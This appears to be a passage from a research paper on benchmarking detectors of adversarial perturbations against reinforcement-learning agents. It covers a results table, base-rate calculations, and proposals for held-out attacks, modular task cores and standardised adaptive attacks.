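| Attacked steps with a changed action | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Steps caught: action changed | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Steps caught: action unchanged | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Steps caught: all attacked | 50% | 52% | 13% |
| Episodes caught | 96% (93–99) | 91% (86–96) | 38% (25–51) |
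| Episodes caught within 10 steps | 62% | 55% | 9% |
| Episodes caught by the baseline | 90% | 58% | 30% |

For the fast gradient sign method alone, a paper could truthfully report a detection rate of 96%, 80%, 62% or 50%. With the card, readers can see what each figure counts, and that 96% is a weak result because the baseline reaches 90%. The detector's main advantage is against the reused perturbation, where it beats the baseline by 33 percentage points.

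Readers can also calculate figures that the card does not list. If one episode in 100 is attacked with the fast gradient sign method, about 43% of the episodes with an alarm are attacked ones. The response lowers return by 4 points in a clean episode and raises it by 235 in an attacked one, so it improves average return once more than about 1.7% of episodes are attacked. Against the adaptive attacker, it raises return by only 35 points, and the threshold rises to about 10%.

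In the adaptive column, each detector, including the baseline, faces an attack designed against it. The baseline's 30% is close to the new detector's 38%, and the new detector's interval is wide, so there isn't enough evidence to say with confidence that the new detector is better against an informed attacker.

### Objections to a common standard

There is a serious risk that researchers will tune their detectors to a public suite. PEDM's results show that a good score on familiar disturbances may be a poor guide to performance on new ones. Even without deliberate tuning, ranking many detectors overstates the winner's performance. If 20 equally good detectors have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best will appear almost 4 points better than it is, on average.

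Organisers can keep some attacks and trained agents secret and run submitted detectors on them. The secret attacks should differ in kind from the public ones, because a familiar attack with a new budget is a weak test. Someone has to host these tests for years. Each published score reveals a little about the secret attacks and agents, so the organisers would have to limit submissions and replace the secret attacks from time to time. A large gap between public and secret results would be a warning that a detector may not generalise beyond the public attacks and agents.

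A single protocol cannot suit both games and robots, because the same attack budget can be a severe threat in one task and a trivial one in another. Under the fast gradient sign method, the undefended DQN agents in *RoAd-RL* scored 0.79 on the lander task and 0.97 on the highway task. Defences do not transfer well either. Rounding the readings to a few levels, a defence taken from image classification, lowered the lander score from 0.79 to 0.55.

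Setting attack budgets by how much they reduce the agent's return removes part of this problem. A benchmark can address the rest by having a small required core and optional parts. The core might consist of the lander, one walking robot and one image-based game, while cars, robot arms, teams of agents and backdoors would be optional. Mittag and colleagues used this approach in their work on faults and reported results for disturbances outside the core separately.

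However, a core that works everywhere tends to leave out the hardest cases, and researchers may run only the optional parts that suit their detector. The report card should therefore list the parts they did not run, and the organisers should not combine all tasks into one average.

The benchmark would need about 41,500 episodes, a little over a third of the 115,200 that *RoAd-RL* has already run. Five tasks with ten policies each, 30 attack settings, and 20 episodes per policy and setting make 30,000 attacked episodes. Clean runs for fitting, calibration and testing add another 11,500 if each policy gets 230. The organisers would train the 50 policies and record the static attacks once, and every later study could reuse them. A small group would mainly need to do the runs in which the agent responds to alarms and the adaptive test. Attacking half the steps in 200 walker episodes, with 100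 gradient calculations per attacked step, takes ten million calculations, or just under three hours per setting at one millisecond each. Image-based agents would take longer, and tests on real robots would remain expensive.

**Adaptive tests are difficult to standardise.** This objection is the hardest to answer. An adaptive attack has to be designed for the detector it is meant to evade, so a fixed attack used on every detector is not adaptive.

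A benchmark can fix the attacker's knowledge, goal and effort instead of the specific attack. Zhang and colleagues do this for image filters by having the attacker calculate gradients through each filter, or approximate them if the filter has none. They also describe WMAttack, which automatically searches for the most damaging combination of attack type, budget, number of steps and timing within a fixed number of trials. For detectors, the search would be for the perturbation that reduces the agent's return the most while keeping the detector's score below its threshold.

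Such a procedure works less well for some designs. DEXTER's decision trees have no useful gradients, and its score covers a ten-step window, so a perturbation now also affects the score for the next nine steps. If the approximation is poor, the search fails and the detector looks secure. The standard procedure should therefore be a minimum, and researchers who know their detector's weak points should add a stronger attack of their own. The organisers should also let others submit attacks on published detectors and lower the listed detection rates when one succeeds.
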